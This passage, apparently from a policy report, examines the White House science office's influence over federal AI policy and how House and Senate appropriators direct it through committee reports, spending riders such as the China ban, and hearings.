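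Critics also question the reasoning behind the program. Kratsios has argued that science is slowing down and that researchers must adapt to AI. In *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, Donovan (2026) calls the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak. If Donovan is right, supporters have to justify reorganizing federal research around AI by showing what AI can add, not by claiming that the existing system is failing.

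The White House released its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) in August. The CHIPS and Science Act requires the OSTP director to submit such a strategy to Congress after each new National Security Strategy. The document guides agencies on organizing research for national security, while a separate memo sets the administration's research budget priorities for fiscal 2028. Stan noted that the strategy's list of 15 critical technologies omits open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify and which the Action Plan had encouraged a year earlier.

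Two other recent orders deal with matters where OSTP has little power of its own. The first, from 11 December 2025, concerns state AI laws. Taft's *Executive Order 14148*, a law firm's guide to several orders, describes the December order's aim as replacing fragmented state rules with a single national framework. OSTP can advise on such a framework, but only Congress or the courts can override a state law. The Action Plan had already assigned its main tasks on state regulation to the Federal Communications Commission and OMB. OMB was to work with agencies to limit some funding for states with burdensome rules.

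The second order, from 2 June 2026, called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, Commerce used export controls to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. Commerce had the legal authority to act, whatever advice OSTP gave.

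### How much influence this gives OSTP

The case for OSTP's influence rests on its job, which is to advise and coordinate, so having few tasks of its own doesn't mean the office has failed. The Blueprint was published as a white paper with no legal force, but within 13 months a President had told OMB to use it in writing requirements for federal agencies. Kratsios then helped write a plan that assigned work across the government, and the administration cited that plan when it asked Congress for more money for NIST's AI center. OSTP has only a few dozen employees on its own payroll and could not run these programs itself, but it can help decide which ones other agencies pursue.

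OSTP helps prepare the research budget, so it can also push for AI funding before Congress sees the requests. If it succeeds, the CJS Subcommittee may find OSTP's priorities in the requests for NSF and NIST but not in the OSTP account.

However, OSTP needed someone more powerful to adopt its ideas each time. OMB had to turn the Blueprint's advice into rules, which became a target for revision as soon as the presidency changed hands. Presidents have also put other officials in charge of AI policy. Biden chose a deputy chief of staff to chair his AI council, and Trump divided responsibility for the Action Plan among three advisers. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led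 by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

It is also hard to tell how much OSTP changed what agencies did. The Action Plan supported the national AI research resource, for example, but NSF had already launched its pilot in 2024. The best evidence of influence would be an agency dropping its own preference in favor of OSTP's, and none of these documents records such a case.

The documents suggest that OSTP has real influence when the President backs it but little power to insist on its policies without his support. Congress can give the office duties that are harder for a President to discard, as it did in the 2020 Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, but neither was a CJS bill. The House Science Committee is now considering a renewal of the 2020 Act and could use it to require OSTP to report how many people work in its AI office.

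## What the record of congressional oversight shows

Appropriators can direct OSTP every year through report language, riders and hearings. The OSTP sections of the House committee's two most recent CJS reports contain instructions on scientific publishing, RNA and soil, but none on AI. Congress has used its spending power most forcefully against the office over its dealings with China and a memo on access to research papers. It could use that power in the same way on AI.

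### Instructions in the committee reports

The table compares the OSTP sections of the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), the Senate Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2026 report, and the House committee's fiscal 2027 report (2026).

| Subject | House, fiscal 2026 | Senate, fiscal 2026 | House, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
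| 2022 memo on public access to research | Protect authors' rights; supply a cost analysis if keeping the memo | Clarify guidance on authors' rights | Brief the committee on the repeal within 30 days |
| RNA sequencing | Write a plan for federal agencies | Write a plan for federal agencies | — |
| Soil carbon | Lead an interagency research committee | — | Lead an interagency research committee |
| Permanent standard time | — | Coordinate an assessment of its effects | — |
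| National Biotechnology Initiative | — | — | Report on the resources it would need within 120 days |
| AI | — | — | — |

Some of these instructions are firmer than others. Both committees directed OSTP to write the RNA plan, but the Senate committee only encouraged the office to look into permanent standard time.

The joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, excerpted in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), kept both chambers' instructions in force unless the negotiators overrode them. OSTP therefore had several new assignments from the appropriators in the year after the AI Action Plan came out. None of the assignments in the OSTP sections of the two committee reports concerned the plan.

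It is harder to tell whether OSTP carried out these instructions. The House committee repeated its soil carbon instruction almost word for word for fiscal 2027, which suggests that OSTP had not set up the research committee by May 2026. But this is weak evidence, because appropriators often carry paragraphs over from one year to the next.

House appropriators give instructions on AI to agencies that spend more money than OSTP. For fiscal 2026, they told NSF to prioritize research on national security needs, including AI and quantum computing. They also recommended between $23.8 million and $50 million for NASA to expand its high-end computing program, including computers for AI. A year later they raised that range to $62 million to $75 million, so the minimum was nearly eight times OSTP's appropriation.

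The committee has not explained why it leaves AI out of its instructions to OSTP. It may do so because OSTP has no AI program to expand or cut. The Republican majority may also have seen little need to direct an office whose AI policy it supported.

In its biotechnology instruction, the committee asks OSTP to report what resources a National Biotechnology Initiative in the Executive Office of the President would need. The committee could easily add a similar sentence to request the yearly funding estimate that the 2020 Act requires for the National AI Initiative Office.

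### Spending plans and advance notice

Section 528 of H.R. 8845, the fiscal 2027 bill now before Congress, would give OSTP 45 days after the bill becomes law to send both Appropriations Committees a spending plan signed by its director.

That plan could show how much OSTP intends to spend on AI, but section 528 does not set a level of detail or require OSTP to publish the plan. The fiscal 2026 House bill did require NASA to break its plan down by activity. If the committee wanted similar detail from OSTP, it could ask for the number of staff working on AI, including those on loan from other agencies.

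Section 505 would also require an agency to notify both committees 30 days before shifting funds during the year in a way that creates or eliminates a program, reorganizes or renames an office, or reduces the number of personnel by 5 percent. For an office with 33 full-time equivalents, 5 percent is fewer than two positions.

If OSTP wanted to shift money to create a new AI office, it would probably have to tell the appropriations committees first. The section requires only notice, so the committees could object to the change but could not veto it. It is unclear how the section would apply if the director moved a few people from biotechnology to AI, since Congress does not divide OSTP's appropriation into programs.

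Some of the bill's other reporting requirements do not apply to OSTP. Commerce, NASA and NSF must report quarterly on official travel to China, and those three agencies and the Justice Department must report quarterly on their unspent balances.

### The China rider and the 2011 dispute

Congress first barred OSTP and NASA from bilateral dealings with China in April 2011, in section 1340 of the law that funded the government for the rest of that fiscal year. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who then chaired the CJS Subcommittee, was the ban's main advocate. He had long criticized China's human rights record and was also worried about espionage.

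In early May, John Holdren, President Obama's OSTP director, told the subcommittee that the administration did not think the ban covered talks held under the President's constitutional power to conduct diplomacy. John Culberson, a Texas Republican on the subcommittee, warned that any such contact would put OSTP's funding at risk.

Days later, OSTP took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington, both on innovation policy and as part of the two governments' annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. Its participation cost about $3,500.

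Two parts of the government then reached opposite conclusions about whether OSTP had broken the law. In September 2011, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that Congress could not use a funding ban to stop the President from choosing OSTP officials to conduct diplomacy. On that view, OSTP could disregard section 1340 when it took part in diplomatic talks.

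In October the Government Accountability Office found that OSTP had violated section 1340. It found that OSTP had also violated the Antideficiency Act by spending money for a purpose Congress had barred it from funding. The auditors did not rule on the constitutional argument. They said their job was to apply the law as Congress had passed it and that an enacted law is presumed constitutional.

No court settled the disagreement, but Congress controlled OSTP's budget. For fiscal 2012, it cut the office's appropriation by 32 percent, from about $6.6 million to $4.5 million, a reduction roughly 600 times what OSTP had spent on the talks.

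The dispute likely contributed to the cut, given the timing and Culberson's warning, but it may not have been the only cause. Congress was reducing spending across the government that year, and OSTP no longer had to pay for PCAST.

Congress has kept a version of the ban ever since, including when Democrats controlled the House. The version in H.R. 8845, section 526, would stop OSTP from using the bill's funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a later law authorizes the specific activity.

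OSTP could also go ahead if it consulted the FBI and certified that the activity posed no risk of passing technology or information with national or economic security implications to China or a Chinese-owned company. It would also have to certify that the activity would not knowingly involve officials whom the US government had found to be directly involved in human rights violations. OSTP would have to send the certification to the FBI and both Appropriations Committees at least 30 days before the activity, with its agenda, main participants, place and time.

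Section 526 is the clearest limit on OSTP's AI work in the bill's general provisions, though it does not mention AI. If the President wanted OSTP to negotiate an AI safety agreement with China or run a joint project with a Chinese AI developer such as DeepSeek, the office would need a certification or a new law before using its CJS appropriation for that work. The 30-day notice would be a particular problem in an emergency, when the two governments might need to talk within days.

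The ban covers bilateral dealings, so OSTP could still attend a multilateral meeting that included China. It also would not stop the State Department from negotiating with China on AI. Because the ban covers only money from the CJS bill, Kratsios might argue that he could take part as APST, a post the bill does not fund.

The 2011 rider did not keep OSTP out of the talks, because the administration had a constitutional argument for ignoring it. That argument would be strongest for diplomacy and much weaker if Congress barred OSTP from, say, running a domestic AI program. Even when the executive branch thinks a rider is unconstitutional, it has to consider how appropriators might respond in the next year's budget.

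### The 2022 public access memo

The public access dispute concerns a policy that OSTP itself wrote. On 25 August 2022, the office directed federal agencies to ensure that papers from research they fund are free to read as soon as they are published. Ambrose (2022) reported in *White House Moves to Make Federally Funded Research Free Upon Publication* that the change was due by 2026 but that many questions remained about how agencies would carry it out. Supporters of the policy argue that the public should be able to read research it has paid for.

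Appropriators in both chambers objected to how the policy might affect authors. The Senate committee wanted researchers to be free to choose where they publish and under what license. The House Appropriations Committee complained that the Biden administration had not provided a cost analysis the committee had requested. It also told OSTP not to require authors to put an article in a public repository without the rights holder's consent.

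These instructions cover both what an OSTP policy should say and when the office should report on it. The committee could be equally specific about an AI policy document, for example by telling OSTP to add or remove a recommendation.

By May 2026, the question was how quickly OSTP would withdraw the memo. According to the House Appropriations Committee, the fiscal 2026 joint statement recognized that OSTP was already repealing the memo. If the negotiators wrote nothing more, OSTP's slow progress is not clear evidence that it disobeyed an order.

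House Republicans nonetheless added a ban to H.R. 8845. Section 550 would stop agencies from using money from "this or any other Act" to carry out the 2022 memo, so it would also cover research agencies that the CJS Subcommittee does not fund, such as the National Institutes of Health. The ban would apply as long as the memo remained in place, so agencies could not keep following the memo while OSTP finished repealing it.

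The ban might still leave much of the policy in place. SPARC, a group that campaigns for open access, notes that President Trump issued an order on "gold standard science" in May 2025 and that OSTP told agencies the next month to write plans to carry it out. Agencies used those plans to show how their public access programs served the order's goals. An agency could argue that it was continuing its program under Trump's order, not the Biden-era memo.

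A rider modeled on section 550 could name the AI Action Plan and block agencies from carrying it out. It would have a similar weakness, since Commerce could keep testing AI models under its own legal authority. To stop an activity, Congress would have to describe that activity in the rider.

### Letters and hearings

Congress has questioned OSTP's AI policy mostly outside the appropriations process. In January 2023, two House Republican chairmen, Frank Lucas of the Science Committee and James Comer of the Oversight Committee, wrote to Arati Prabhakar, then the OSTP director, about the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They argued that the blueprint sent conflicting messages about federal AI policy. At the time, NIST was about to publish the AI risk framework that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act.

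The Blueprint's disclaimer that it was not government policy partly weakens this criticism, because companies did not have to choose which document to obey. But the White House had published principles for "automated systems" just before NIST issued its guidance on AI systems, and a company that chose to follow both would have had to work out how they fitted together.

The House Science Committee also held the two main House hearings on Kratsios's work in 2026. One of its subcommittees heard him testify about the AI Action Plan on 14 January, and the full committee questioned him about the research budget on 22 July.

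His July testimony on the Genesis Mission and the expected fall in research funding was relevant to the CJS Subcommittee, which decides how much NSF and NASA can spend. But the House Appropriations Committee had already approved its bill by then.

A hearing before the CJS Subcommittee would have more effect on OSTP's funding, as Holdren's did in 2011. Members could ask how many people at OSTP work on AI, who pays them and what the office would do with more money, and use the answers when writing the next bill. The House Appropriations Committee has also directed every agency in the CJS bill to answer written follow-up questions by the committee's deadlines.

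### After the November 2026 election

Democrats won the House in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January 2027. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), Zoe Lofgren of California, who is expected to chair the Science Committee, said she wanted legislation that was "more prescriptive on how money is spent". Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, said Congress would have to give the administration "much less discretion".

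Their main complaint is about the research agencies. Lofgren accused the administration of withholding money that Congress had told agencies to spend and using it for "pet projects". She plans to examine canceled Energy Department grants, withheld NSF funds and the role of political appointees in choosing which research to support.

OSTP awards few if any large research grants, so rules designed to make NSF spend its money would have little direct effect on OSTP. More prescriptive language for OSTP could instead set aside part of its appropriation for AI coordination or require a public count of the staff who work on it. Lofgren named AI, quantum technology and fusion energy as her three legislative priorities, though she told FedScoop that the politics of AI might make a bill harder to pass.

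As chair of the Science Committee, Lofgren could write new duties for OSTP into a renewal of the 2020 Act, but the CJS Subcommittee would still draft the office's appropriation. Grace Meng is likely to be the subcommittee's next chair because House Democrats usually promote a panel's ranking member when they win the majority, though the party still has to approve its subcommittee chairs.

How much Meng can change will depend partly on when Congress finishes the fiscal 2027 bill. If it finishes in December, the current Republican majority will negotiate for the House. If it passes another stopgap lasting until February or March, H.R. 8845 will expire with the old Congress and a Democratic House will negotiate the replacement. Democrats could then try to drop the public access ban or add instructions on AI, but the Senate and President Trump would have to agree. The China rider is more likely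 to survive, since earlier Democratic majorities kept it.

A spokesperson for Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who now chairs the Science Committee, did not respond to FedScoop's questions about the Democrats' plans. But the fiscal 2026 House report makes a Republican case for discretion. It called the administration's proposals to reorganize agencies "long overdue" and said agencies need enough flexibility to deal with circumstances Congress could not foresee when it reviewed the budget.

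That argument is strong for OSTP's AI work because appropriators may settle the office's funding months before a new model or security incident changes what advice the President needs. OSTP has so few staff on its own payroll that even a modest set-aside for one AI project could prevent the director from moving people to a more urgent one. The administration can also make the constitutional argument from 2011, that Congress should not use money to control whom the President relies on for diplomacy.

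These arguments are weaker against a reporting requirement. OSTP could tell Congress how many people work on AI, and roughly what they cost, without giving up the power to reassign them or revealing the advice they give the President.

House Republicans have also been willing to limit the administration's discretion when they disagree with it. In fiscal 2026 they encouraged it to work with universities on a new way of paying for research overhead, an effort that involved OSTP. For fiscal 2027, section 542 of H.R. 8845 would instead require Commerce, NASA and NSF to keep applying negotiated overhead rates as they did in fiscal 2024.

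The House Appropriations Committee said in its 2025 report that agencies' freedom to move money depends on "comity", or mutual respect, between Congress and the executive branch. If that respect broke down, the committee said, it might write detailed limits into law, and agencies would then need new legislation to change how they used the money. Lofgren and Ross argue that the administration has already given Congress reason to do this.
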